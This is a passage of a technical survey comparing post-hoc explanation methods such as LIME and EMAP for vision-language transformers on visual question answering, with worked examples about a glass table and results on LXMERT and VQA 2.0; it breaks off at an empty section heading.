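# Comparing post-hoc explanation methods for vision-language transformers on visual question answering

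## What a visual question answering model computes and what an explanation must recover

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and returns an answer that is usually only a word or two long. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version of the task, in which people may ask anything about the image, and named helping visually impaired people as one use.

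Many systems that do this are vision-language transformers, which process an image and a text together through layers of attention (an operation that updates each piece of the input with a weighted mix of other pieces). Nobody can tell why a model gave an answer by reading its millions or billions of learned weights, so post-hoc explanation methods try to supply the reason after training, without changing the model. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed 55 publications on explaining attention-based models, most of them for language or for vision and language. They found no shared definition of a valid explanation and little consistency in how researchers evaluate one.

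A useful explanation distinguishes between the different ways a model could have reached its answer. *DIME* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a glass table with a bottle on it, paired with the question "What is the table made of?" The model's answer, "glass", is correct, but the bottle and a wine glass elsewhere in the picture are also glass, so a model could answer correctly without identifying the table. It could even do so without seeing the picture, if "glass" was a common enough answer to questions about tables in its training data.

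### Three kinds of model and the score to explain

Every method here needs a number to explain, the target score. Where that number comes from depends on the model.

*LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) is the model that appears most often in this literature. An object detector first finds 36 regions in the image. Each region enters the network as a vector that combines the coordinates of its box with 2,048 numbers describing its content. A tokenizer splits the question into words or parts of words. Nine layers then process the words alone, and five process the regions alone. In five further cross-modality layers, each word vector takes in a weighted sum of the region vectors, and vice versa. A special marker placed before the first word of the question has its own vector, which serves after the last layer as the joint summary of image and question.

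A classifier turns the summary into one score for each answer on a fixed list. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) report a list of about 3,100 answers for the VQA 2.0 dataset. *ViLT* (2021), which introduced a transformer without an object detector, uses 3,129 and describes converting free-form answers into classes as common practice.

For the table, the target score is the logit of "glass", the raw score before softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Softmax divides exp(score of "glass") by the sum of exp(score) over all answers, so hiding part of the image can raise the probability of "glass" merely because the score of "wood" fell. The logit avoids this problem, and *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to prefer it: a simple linear model fits it better.

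The researcher also chooses which answer to explain, and it need not be the one the model gave. In an example from Qin and colleagues, LXMERT answers "no" to a question about bad breath where "yes" is correct. They explain the score of "yes", and most of the attributions (the scores the method assigns to pieces of the input) are negative. A reader who thought they explained "no" would wrongly conclude that most of those pieces counted against "no".

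CLIP is a different sort of network, and its designers did not build it to answer questions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced it as a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. One encoder turns the image into a unit vector u, and another turns the text into a unit vector v. *DiffCLIP* (2025) writes the score as the dot product u·v divided by a temperature τ, a constant that sets the scale. To use CLIP for VQA, Qin and colleagues join the question and a candidate answer into one text and score the image against it. The target score then measures how well the photograph matches "What is the table made of?" followed by "glass".

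CLIP combines image and text only in the final product, so it has no cross-modality layers to inspect. Its text input also includes the answer, so a method applied to CLIP can give credit to the word "glass", which LXMERT never receives. Word scores for the two models therefore measure different things even when the question is identical.

Generative models generate their answers as text. In LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), CLIP's image encoder produces a grid of image features, and a learned projection converts them into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes these vectors as prefix tokens, which the language model receives together with the question tokens to generate the answer one token at a time. Alibaba's Qwen-VL models follow broadly the same design. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi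 and Cordy, 2026) studies LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5, and uses the model's confidence in a chosen output as the target score.

If the output is the single token "glass", the model's confidence in it is one probability, and researchers often take its logarithm. For a longer output, they add the log-probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the image, the question and the preceding tokens. If the reply is "The table is made of glass", they can score the whole sentence or only "glass". The whole-sentence score combines the probability of "glass", the word that answers the question, with those of several words that grammar alone makes likely, whatever the image shows. A score for "glass" alone leaves out those other probabilities, but it is still conditional on the preceding words, which already limit the likely answers to materials.

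For any model, the target score must change when the input changes slightly. Lyu and colleagues tried their method on a neural-symbolic VQA system that outputs a single discrete answer and no scores. Small changes to the input left the answer unchanged, so the method often had nothing to attribute.

### VQA 2.0 and the answers that need no picture

Most of the tests use VQA 2.0, which was created because models had learned to answer from the question alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how far this could go in the original VQA dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was 87% accurate. This was partly because people wrote their questions while looking at the image, so they rarely asked about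 things that weren't there, such as a clock tower in a picture without one.

Goyal and colleagues looked for a second image for every question, similar to the first but with a different answer. For the glass table, this could be a similar photograph of a wooden one. A model that ignores the image must give the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong. Making every answer equally common across the dataset would not have helped, because a model could still guess the answer from the question's wording.

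Crowd workers chose the partner images. They saw the question, its original answer and the 24 nearest neighbours of the original image, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. The balance is imperfect because the workers found no suitable partner for 22% of the questions (bananas that are not yellow are rare, for example), and for about 9% the majority answer for the new image was the same as for the original.

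Goyal and colleagues took models trained on the original data and tested them on the balanced data. The best model's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. Some of that drop may only be because near-identical images are hard to tell apart. But the accuracy of a model that received no image also fell, from 48.2% to 41.4%, and this could only happen because the questions predicted the answers less well in the balanced data.

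The question alone still helped predict the answer. Retrained on the full balanced set, the question-only model reached 43.0% accuracy, against 24.0% for always answering "yes". Ky and colleagues describe the same reliance on language in current generative models. Anyone explaining an answer on VQA 2.0 must therefore allow that the image may have had little effect on it.

### Regions, words, combinations and features

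People ask four different things of an explanation, and no method family answers all of them.

| What someone wants to know | In the glass-table case | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Which image regions counted | The table, the bottle or the wine glass | LIME, Shapley-based scores, gradient and attention methods |
| Which question words counted | "table", "made" or neither | LIME, Shapley-based scores, gradient and attention methods |
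| How much depended on combining image and question | Whether "table" directed the model to the table | EMAP for a whole dataset, DIME for one answer, some Shapley-based scores |
| Which internal features carried the decision | Perhaps a feature that responds to transparent surfaces | Sparse linear models on the last layer |

LIME randomly hides pieces of the input and fits a linear surrogate model to the resulting changes in the target score. Shapley-based methods average the effect of adding one piece over many combinations of the others. Gradient and attention methods use the transformer's internals, but they usually also produce a map of regions or a ranking of words. Sparse linear models use the internals too, and identify a handful of the network's last-layer features by fitting a new, simpler final layer, so Lyu and colleagues list them among models that are understandable by design.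 EMAP and DIME both split the score into effects of the separate inputs and effects of their combination, and DIME then draws maps of each part.

Region maps and word rankings cannot fill the third row of the table. Suppose a method gives high scores to both the table region and the word "table". The network may have used the word to find the region. Or the region and the word may have raised the score of "glass" independently, the region because it looks like glass and the word because tables in the training data were often glass.

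Two photographs and two questions illustrate the difference. One photograph shows the glass table with its glass bottle, and the other shows a wooden table with the same bottle. The questions are what the table is made of and what the bottle is made of. Swapping the glass table for the wooden one should sharply lower the score of "glass" for the table question but leave it unchanged for the bottle question. A model that adds an image term to a question term cannot do this, because the swap changes the score by the same amount whatever the question is. Hessel and Lee call models of that form additive, and all others interactive.

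A unimodal contribution is the part of the target score that comes from the image or the question alone. In the photograph of the glass table, three glass objects raise the score for "glass" even without the question. The cross-modal interaction is the part that cannot be written as the sum of an image term and a question term, and EMAP gives a formula for separating it out. A network that can model interactions does not necessarily rely on them for a particular answer. LXMERT has five layers for combining the two inputs but may still get "glass" mostly from the bottle and the wine glass.

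### Masking, faithfulness and plausibility

Most of these methods work by removing parts of the input. A unit is a piece of the input that a method can keep or mask: a detected region, a square patch, a superpixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) or a question word. Masking replaces the unit with a neutral baseline. Ky and colleagues blur the image heavily or blank it out, and mask the text tokens. A string of ones and zeros, one digit per unit, describes each partly hidden version of the input, and the model returns a target score for each version. With LXMERT's 36 regions and the six words of the table question, there are 42 units and more than four trillion such versions. Each version requires a run of the model, so the methods have to sample or take shortcuts.

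The choice of unit and baseline can change the explanation. Tan and Bansal set the features of randomly chosen regions to zero during LXMERT's training, so zeroing a region gives that model a kind of input it was trained on. Covering the same part of the photograph with a grey rectangle can have a different effect, because the object detector runs first and may propose different boxes for the altered picture. The network would then receive a different set of regions, not the original set with one blanked out. Qin and colleagues let the user choose how to divide the input into units, and note that their explanations depend on this choice.

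The two standards for judging an explanation are faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model used, and plausibility, which is how well it matches what a person would point to. A map that highlights only the table is plausible, because anyone would look there to answer the question. But if the score of "glass" came from the bottle, the map is unfaithful and hides a fault that an auditor would want to find. A map centred on the bottle would then be faithful, but the model's error would look like a failure of the explanation method.

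A person can judge plausibility by looking at the map or comparing it with a box that someone drew around the table, but measuring faithfulness requires an experiment on the model. The usual experiment is the deletion test, which masks the top-ranked units step by step and records how fast the target score falls. The score may hardly fall when the model can still reach the answer from the question alone.

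## LIME: a linear model fitted around one answer

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) masks parts of the input at random and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed it for any classifier and demonstrated it on text and images. It only needs to run the model on altered inputs and read a score, so the same procedure works for LXMERT, CLIP and LLaVA. LIME assumes that a network too complicated to understand as a whole still behaves roughly like a weighted sum for inputs close to the one being explained, and a person can read the weights of that sum.

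### From masks to weights

In this example, the target score is the logit of "glass" for the photograph of the glass table and the question "What is the table made of?" LIME first divides the input into units. The image units are usually superpixels from a segmentation algorithm, but with LXMERT they can also be the detected regions. Those regions and the words of the question make 42 units in total.

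LIME then draws random masks. In each mask z, 1 means a unit is kept and 0 means it is hidden. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the standard implementation for images, which draws 1,000 masks and hides each unit independently with probability 1/2. The model runs once on each masked input, and LIME records the target score f(z).

Masks that hide little should count for more than masks that hide a lot, so each one gets a weight from a kernel:

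π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

Here D(z) is the distance between the masked input and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes the weight fall quickly with distance. Ribeiro and colleagues leave the distance open, but suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. The implementation that Garreau and Mardaoui analyse uses the cosine distance between the mask and a string of ones. This distance depends only on the share of units hidden. The kernel in that implementation has 2σ² in the denominator and a default width of 0.25.

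The last step fits the surrogate g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … by choosing the intercept b and the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the masks, and Ω penalises complexity. In the original paper, Ω rules out any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights, which keeps the list short for a human reader. Because finding the best K units exactly would take too long, Ribeiro and colleagues pick them with the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. They then refit the chosen units by ordinary least squares. The standard image implementation instead uses ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights and shrinks the weights without setting any to zero.

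The weight of the table region estimates how much the logit of "glass" rises when that region is visible. A negative weight means the unit lowered the score. The usual display can mislead because it highlights only the five superpixels with the largest positive weights. For the question about bad breath, it would leave out most of the explanation, since most of the attributions for "yes" were negative.

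Ribeiro and colleagues name two limits. First, some properties don't belong to any unit. For example, if a model calls sepia photographs "retro", no superpixel is responsible. The question "Is this picture black and white?" would cause the same problem in VQA. Second, if the model is far from linear even near the original input, no weighted sum will describe it well. They suggest checking how closely the surrogate reproduces the scores it was fitted to. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in f(z) that g(z) accounts for.

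Most LIME samples are not very near the original input. If a fair coin decides whether to hide each of 42 units, the average mask hides 21, and only about one mask in twenty hides fewer than 15 or more than 27. A typical sample is a photograph with half its regions missing, paired with a fragment of the question such as "is table made". *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) found that, on ImageNet photographs, the distance from a LIME sample to the original was about 70% of the original's length as a vector of pixel values. The original LIME paper's scheme draws the number of visible units at random before choosing which ones, so it produces lightly masked inputs more often than the coin does. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) proposes sampling separately from different groups of masks as another remedy.

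### One region and one word

There are four possible masks for two units, the table region and the word "table", so the regression can be done by hand. In this example, all four masks have the same weight, and the target score is 0 or 1, or one half where each unit makes its own contribution.

| What the answer needs | Score with neither, region only, word only, both | Weights when LIME masks both inputs together | Intercept | Weights when LIME masks one input and keeps the other |
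|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units (synergy) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 | 1 and 1 |
| Either unit (redundancy) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 and 0 |
| Each unit adds half | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

When all masks count equally, a unit's weight is the average score with the unit visible minus the average score with it hidden. If the answer needs both units (synergy), the region's weight is (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If either unit is enough (redundancy), it is (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The intercept is the average of all four scores minus half the sum of the weights, which is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for synergy and 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for redundancy.

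The joint weights are the same under redundancy and synergy, so an auditor who wants to know which case holds can't tell from them. Under redundancy, the model answers "glass" even when the table region is hidden, because the word "table" is enough. VQA 2.0 was meant to discourage this kind of guessing from language. Under synergy, the model needs both the table region and the word.

The quality of the fit doesn't settle the matter either. In both cases the surrogate misses every one of the four scores by 0.25, and R² is two thirds. When each unit adds half, the fit is exact. A low R² can therefore warn that units interact, but not in which direction. The intercepts do differ, but in a real explanation one intercept absorbs the effects of all 42 units, and nobody could trace it back to a particular pair. What separates the cases is the quantity

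f(both) − f(region only) − f(word only) + f(neither)

which is 1 for synergy, −1 for redundancy and 0 when the units simply add up. A weighted sum of single units has no term for it.

LIME gives different weights when it masks one input at a time. If it masks only the image, hiding the region lowers the score from 1 to 0 under synergy and leaves it at 1 under redundancy. Hiding the word has the same effect if LIME masks only the question. The region and the word therefore each get a weight of 1 under synergy and 0 under redundancy. Lyu and colleagues run LIME on LXMERT this way, and Qin and colleagues do the same for the LIME baselines in their comparison.

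However, the weights no longer add up to the change in the score. They total 2 under synergy and 0 under redundancy. Someone who sees two zeros could conclude that neither the region nor the word mattered, when the model needed at least one of them. The weights also fail to distinguish synergy from redundancy within each input. If the question stays intact and any one of the three glass objects in the photograph is enough for the answer "glass", each object gets a weight of 0.25. Each would also get 0.25 if the model needed all three.

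Separate masking has another weakness when an input matters both on its own and in combination. Lyu and colleagues built a task with a known solution, in which a small network receives two lists of ten random numbers, a and b, and has to decide whether the sum of all twenty numbers plus the products a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … is positive. If masking sets a₁ to zero while b stays intact, the total loses a₁ + a₁b₁, so the weight of a₁ mixes its own contribution with its part in a product. For random numbers of this kind, the mixture should have a correlation of about 0.71 with each component. They measured correlations for LIME of 0.70 with the numbers themselves and 0.63 with the products. On the glass table, plain LIME highlighted parts of the table and the bottle, and the map can't show which of them the question referred to. DIME, covered in its own section below, runs LIME after splitting the model's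 score into what the inputs contribute on their own and what they contribute in combination.

The toy case gives every mask the same weight. A kernel could in principle remove the ambiguity if σ were so small that the fully masked input hardly counted. The surrogate could then fit the other three scores exactly, with weights of 1 and 1 for synergy and 0 and 0 for redundancy, the same values as in separate masking. But with many units, this needs a far steeper kernel than the default. By Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, the default kernel gives a weight of 0.54 to a mask that hides 20 of 42 units and 0.46 to one that hides 22. If the 40 units outside the toy case have no effect on the score, the surrogate's weights for the other two are about 0.52 each for synergy and 0.48 each for redundancy. This difference is too small to detect in the noise of a real run.

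### Where the weights settle

Garreau and Mardaoui asked whether LIME gives sensible results on models simple enough that the right explanation is obvious. They proved that LIME's weights approach fixed values as the number of masks grows, and derived a formula for those values. For a very wide kernel, the formula reduces to the one in the toy case, which is the average score with the unit visible minus the average score with it hidden.

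The theorem also gives a sufficient number of masks, but that number is too large to be of much practical use. It grows with the seventh power of the number of units and with exp(4/σ²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width of 0.25. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the bound is poor for narrow kernels or many units. Because the bound is only a sufficient condition, LIME may stabilize with far fewer masks, but the proof doesn't guarantee that 1,000 are enough.

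More usefully, the limiting weights are linear in the model, so if the target score is a sum of two functions, its LIME weights are the sum of the weights for each. To find out why LXMERT scored "glass" above "wood", one can explain both logits with the same masks and subtract one set of weights from the other. DIME relies on the same property. The property holds exactly for least squares and ridge regression when the masks, kernel and penalty strength are the same, because both methods compute a unit's weight as a fixed weighted sum of the scores. It doesn't hold when the lasso first selects K units, because it may select different units for "glass" and "wood".

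They then worked out the weights for a shape detector, a model that returns 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the kernel is wide. On a handwritten digit, five runs of LIME with 1,000 masks each produced weights close to the predicted values.

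Garreau and Mardaoui find this reassuring because the right superpixels share the credit evenly, but the size of the weights depends on the segmentation. If the segmentation cuts a table into five pieces and the model needs all of them, each piece gets 1/16, for a total of 5/16. The same table in one piece would get 1. Even a sliver of the shape crossing a boundary is enough to halve the weight. The weights of two objects are therefore hard to compare unless the segmentation treated both alike. The toy case extends in the same way, so if any one of p superpixels is enough for the answer, each of them also gets 1/2^(p−1).

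For a model that is a weighted sum of pixel values, the LIME weight of a superpixel is the sum over its pixels of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. Integrated gradients has the same form. It averages the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a pixel changes, along a straight path from the image to a baseline, then multiplies that average by the difference between the image and the baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui therefore expected LIME to resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel, provided the model responds smoothly to its input.

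They compared the top five superpixels from LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 images per model, using the Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists). On small CIFAR-10 images, agreement was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. An index of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three of their five superpixels, still far above the 0.05 expected by chance. Integrated gradients was faster, needing 20 gradient evaluations against LIME's 1,000 model runs. But agreement fell as the networks grew, and all of them were image classifiers. The link between the two methods also disappears for a model with no useful gradients, such as a random forest.

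### Segmentation, fill, kernel and number of masks

LIME's users make several choices before they see a result, and each can change the ranking of the units.

Segmentation determines what can appear in the explanation. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) varied only this step of LIME, for a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same image and computed the rank correlation between runs, which is 1 if the order of the regions never changes. The correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, the default algorithm in image LIME, and 0.79 with SLIC, another superpixel algorithm. It was 0.93 with boxes around the printed text and 0.98 with a plain grid of four by four squares.

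Much of this comes from the number of regions. Each additional region adds a weight to estimate from the same masks, and when Telnoff and colleagues combined the text boxes with ever finer grids, agreement fell to 0.62. But coarse regions merge small, decisive details with their surroundings. Many documents in this dataset carry a printed identification code that reveals their type, and networks learn to use it. In 15 of the 60 images Telnoff and colleagues examined, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. With SLIC, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. This comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because the 15 images were selected using the text-box results. Still, answering a VQA question about a number on a bus or a word on a sign depends on details just as small.

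Detected objects are more meaningful units than superpixels, but a detector's boxes can overlap. If one box covers the table and another covers the table with the bottle on it, masking the features of the first still leaves the network with much of the information about the table through the second. Because the two boxes are partly redundant, LIME divides the credit for the answer between them.

The colour that replaces a masked superpixel also affects the explanation, and published descriptions of LIME's default differ. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the superpixel, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) also names grey as the default. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* and Garreau and Mardaoui describe the default as the superpixel's own mean colour. If the question is "What colour is the hydrant?", replacing a uniformly red patch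 of the hydrant with its mean colour changes almost nothing, so the most important region in the picture gets a weight near zero. Black causes the same problem for dark objects.

Any flat patch also makes the image unlike those in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the table is missing. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) tries to avoid this by filling the gap with plausible content from a generative model. But such a model could redraw the missing table from its visible legs, and LIME would then measure no effect from hiding it.

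The literature on LIME is most confusing about kernel width. Tan and colleagues blame it for LIME's instability. Their kernel is exp(−m/σ²), where m is the number of hidden superpixels. At a width of 0.25, hiding one superpixel reduces a sample's weight to about 10⁻⁷, and hiding half of 20 reduces it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost every sample then has negligible weight, so the penalty on the linear model's coefficients dominates the fit and shrinks them towards zero. Garreau and Mardaoui conclude that the same penalty is small enough to ignore. The conclusions differ because the two papers use different distances. With cosine distance and the same nominal width, a mask that hides half the superpixels keeps a weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues' explanation therefore holds for the kernel they analyse but not for the cosine version. A kernel width of 0.25 doesn't specify the method unless the paper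 also reports the distance.

They measured how much reruns can disagree by explaining classifications of 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each and comparing the top 20 superpixels. At a kernel width of 0.25, the Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 masks, which means two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 superpixels. Dropping the kernel made the results more stable.

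Tan and colleagues' variant samples masks with probability proportional to the kernel instead of weighting them afterwards, and they report stable results after 200 to 400 masks. However, at a kernel width of 0.25, their formula keeps each superpixel with a probability above 0.9999998. If their experiments used this formula, almost every sample was the unaltered photograph, and agreement between seeds would be weak evidence that the explanation was informative.

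Reruns also differ because each one draws a different thousand masks, a tiny sample of the four trillion possible. If the table region happens to be visible more often in masks where the bottle is also visible, LIME will attribute some of the bottle's effect to the table. Qin and colleagues' reruns of LIME on LXMERT had a rank correlation of 0.71 for the image and 0.92 for the question, which has far fewer units.

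Halving the random error takes about four times as many masks, and each mask requires a run of the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the Inception image network. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but no more accurate. It is better to run LIME several times and trust only the units that consistently rank near the top.

### Models that return only text

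LIME needs a score for every mask, which an open generative model such as LLaVA can provide directly. The researcher feeds the original answer, "glass", to the model with each masked input and records the answer's log-probability. For a single-token answer, this takes one forward pass per mask. The model shouldn't generate a new answer each time, because the scores could then refer to "glass" for one mask and "wood" for the next.

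A closed model may return only text. LIME can still be used, because Ribeiro and colleagues' definition allows f to be a yes-or-no indicator as well as a probability. The researcher can record 1 when the reply is "glass" and 0 otherwise. However, this indicator misses any change in probability that doesn't change the reply. If masking the table lowers the model's probability of "glass" from 0.99 to 0.55, the most likely reply is still "glass" and the indicator stays at 1. If no mask changes the reply, every weight is zero. Lyu and colleagues had this problem with their neural-symbolic system, even after they assigned a score of 1 to the answer it gave and −1 to all the others.

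The indicator is more useful if the closed model samples its words according to their probabilities, as chat systems commonly do, because the reply is then "glass" with exactly the probability that the researcher cannot see. Since LIME averages over many masks, one reply per mask is enough to estimate the weights that the hidden probabilities would give, though with more noise. For a fixed number of calls, trying new masks is better than repeating old ones. With 800 equally weighted masks, the standard error of a weight is at most about 0.035, so a unit has to change the probability of "glass" by roughly 0.07 before its effect can be distinguished from noise.

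The problem with softmax returns because these weights describe the probability, not the logit, and a single reply cannot be converted from one to the other. The researcher also needs a rule for handling replies such as "It looks like glass" or "a transparent material", and the choice of rule can change the weights.

Some services return log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens. LIME can use these as long as "glass" is among them, but it may drop off the list under heavy masking, and any value the researcher fills in for it will affect the regression. The researcher could instead ask the model to state its confidence for every mask, but LIME would then be explaining the number the model writes, which may not match the probability of its answer.

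## EMAP: how much the answers depend on combining image and question

LIME's weighted sum has no term for a combination of region and word, so it can give the same weights whether a model needs both or only one of them. EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection) measures the combined effect, but for the whole image and the whole question rather than for regions and words. Hessel and Lee proposed it in 2020 as a check on trained classifiers. It removes everything that depends on the pairing of image and question from a model's scores, then counts how many answers are still right.

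### Every question with every image

EMAP doesn't mask anything. It takes N questions and their images from a test set and runs the model on all N × N pairings, most of which put a question together with somebody else's picture. Let f(q, i) be the logit of one answer for question q and image i. Averaging f over all the images gives the score that the question earns whatever the picture shows. Averaging it over all the questions gives the score that the picture earns whatever the question. Both averages contain the answer's overall mean score, so their sum counts that mean twice, and EMAP subtracts it once:

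additive score(q, i) = average for q over all images + average for i over all questions − average over all pairings

The interaction is what remains of f(q, i) after subtracting the additive score. One equation in Hessel and Lee's paper has a plus sign before the last term, but their algorithm and worked example both use a minus sign. *MultiViz* (2022), a toolkit for visualising multimodal models, also uses the minus sign in its formula for the interaction.

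Suppose the target score is the logit of "glass", and the test set has two photographs and two questions. One question is about the table, and the other is about the colour of the wall, for which "glass" is a poor answer for either photograph.

| Logit of "glass" | Photograph of the glass table | Photograph of the wooden table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the table made of?" | 6 | 2 | 4 |
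| "What colour is the wall?" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

For the table question and the glass table, the additive score is 4 + 3.5 − 2.5 = 5. The model's score was 6, so the interaction is 6 − 5 = +1. The same calculation applies to the other three cells.

| Additive score and interaction | Photograph of the glass table | Photograph of the wooden table |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the table made of?" | 5 and +1 | 3 and −1 |
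| "What colour is the wall?" | 2 and −1 | 0 and +1 |

Swapping the glass table for the wooden one lowers the additive score for "glass" by 2 points under both questions. It lowers the model's score by 4 points under the first question and doesn't change it under the second. The interactions account for this difference. In a two-by-two table they all have the same size, a quarter of 6 − 2 − 1 + 1, which is the same four-term difference that separated synergy from redundancy in the LIME example. The −1 for the glass table under the wall question cancels what the additive score adds for that photograph under every question, so it doesn't mean that the glass table made "glass" a worse answer there.

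The example also shows why swapping the image and measuring the change in score isn't enough. Under the table question, the score falls by 4, half from the additive score and half from the interaction, but separating the two requires the second question.

To measure accuracy, EMAP repeats the calculation for every answer on the model's list, then picks the answer with the highest additive score for each of the N original pairs.

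### The closest additive model

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model has a smaller sum of squared differences from the original scores over all N × N pairings. An additive model of the table has 2N numbers to choose, one per question and one per image. The squared error is a convex function of those numbers, so any point where all its derivatives are zero is a global minimum. The derivatives are zero when the differences sum to zero along every row and column, as +1 and −1 do above, and the averages satisfy this condition.

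The additive scores that minimize the squared error are unique, but the split of each score between question and image is not, because adding a constant to every question's number and subtracting it from every image's number changes none of the sums. It would therefore be meaningless to say that the question supplied 4 of a score's 5 points and the image 1. Only the differences between questions, and between images, are fixed. With several possible answers, the squared error is a separate sum for each answer, so the proof applies to each in turn.

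The EMAP projection is the additive model whose scores are closest to the original model's, but another additive model could answer more questions correctly.

### What the projection costs LXMERT

Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on data where the right result was known. They drew pairs of random vectors with 100 numbers each, labelled each pair by whether the dot product was positive or negative, and discarded pairs whose dot product was close to zero. They then used random matrices to turn the two vectors into a "text" input of 1,000 numbers and an "image" input of 2,000. Neither vector alone predicts the label. A feed-forward network reached 99.0% accuracy on this task and fell to 53.8% after EMAP, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel fell from 99.6% to 49.4%. A linear model, which is already additive, scored 52.8% before and after.

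They then ran LXMERT on VQA 2.0 and on GQA, another question-answering dataset balanced to require both the image and the question. The figures are averages over 15 random samples of 500 questions each.

| Dataset | LXMERT | LXMERT after EMAP | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

On VQA 2.0, LXMERT beat constant guessing by about 47 points, and it lost 30 of those points when EMAP removed the interactions between image and question. On GQA, it lost 19 points of a 42-point lead. These large drops are good evidence that LXMERT combined the image with the question on these datasets.

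Most of the accuracy LXMERT keeps after the projection probably comes from the question. Hessel and Lee note that text-only networks reached 44.3% on the full VQA 2.0 test set and 41.1% on GQA's, about the same as LXMERT after the projection. A text-only network is an additive model whose image term is zero, so the VQA 2.0 comparison also suggests that a more accurate additive model than the projection exists, although the test questions weren't the same.

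### Seven tasks where little is lost

Hessel and Lee got different results on seven tasks that nobody had balanced. In these tasks, the model classifies Instagram, Twitter or Reddit posts containing an image and text by properties such as intent or sentiment. For each task, they trained an additive linear model and several interactive ones, then applied EMAP to the best interactive model. The measures differ by task and include AUC and F1. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a positive example above a negative one, and F1 combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right.

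| Task | Measure | Additive linear model | Best interactive model | The same model after EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: intent | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: how the meanings of image and text relate | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: how far image and text overlap | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: what the image adds to the text | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which of two posts is more popular | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
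| Twitter: sentiment, small dataset | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, larger dataset | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

In the last row, a polynomial support vector machine beat the linear model by almost five points and kept nearly all of that lead after EMAP removed every interaction between text and image. The kernel must therefore have helped with patterns within the text or within the image. Comparing a simple architecture with a more expressive one thus can't establish that the expressive one combines its inputs.

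EMAP hardly changed the individual predictions either. On six of the tasks, the model and its projection chose the same label at least 95% of the time. The exception was the Twitter task about what the image adds, where they agreed on 85.5% of posts. The best model on that task was a version of LXMERT that also received the linear model's scores.

Tasks like these may still require combining the two inputs. For example, the questions "Is the table made of glass?" and "Is the table made of wood?" form four pairs with the two earlier photographs. "Yes" is correct for one question per photograph and one photograph per question. If a model answers all four correctly and with equal confidence, every average is the same, so EMAP gives "yes" the same score for every pair. Hessel and Lee checked how common cases that an additive model cannot fit are. With one yes-or-no feature in each input, there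 are 16 possible logical functions, and additive models fit 14 of them. With three features in each input, they sampled more than five million random logical circuits and found none that an additive model fitted perfectly. They leave open whether the social media tasks need no combination, or whether the models had too few examples or represented each input too poorly to learn one.

### What the accuracy gap misses

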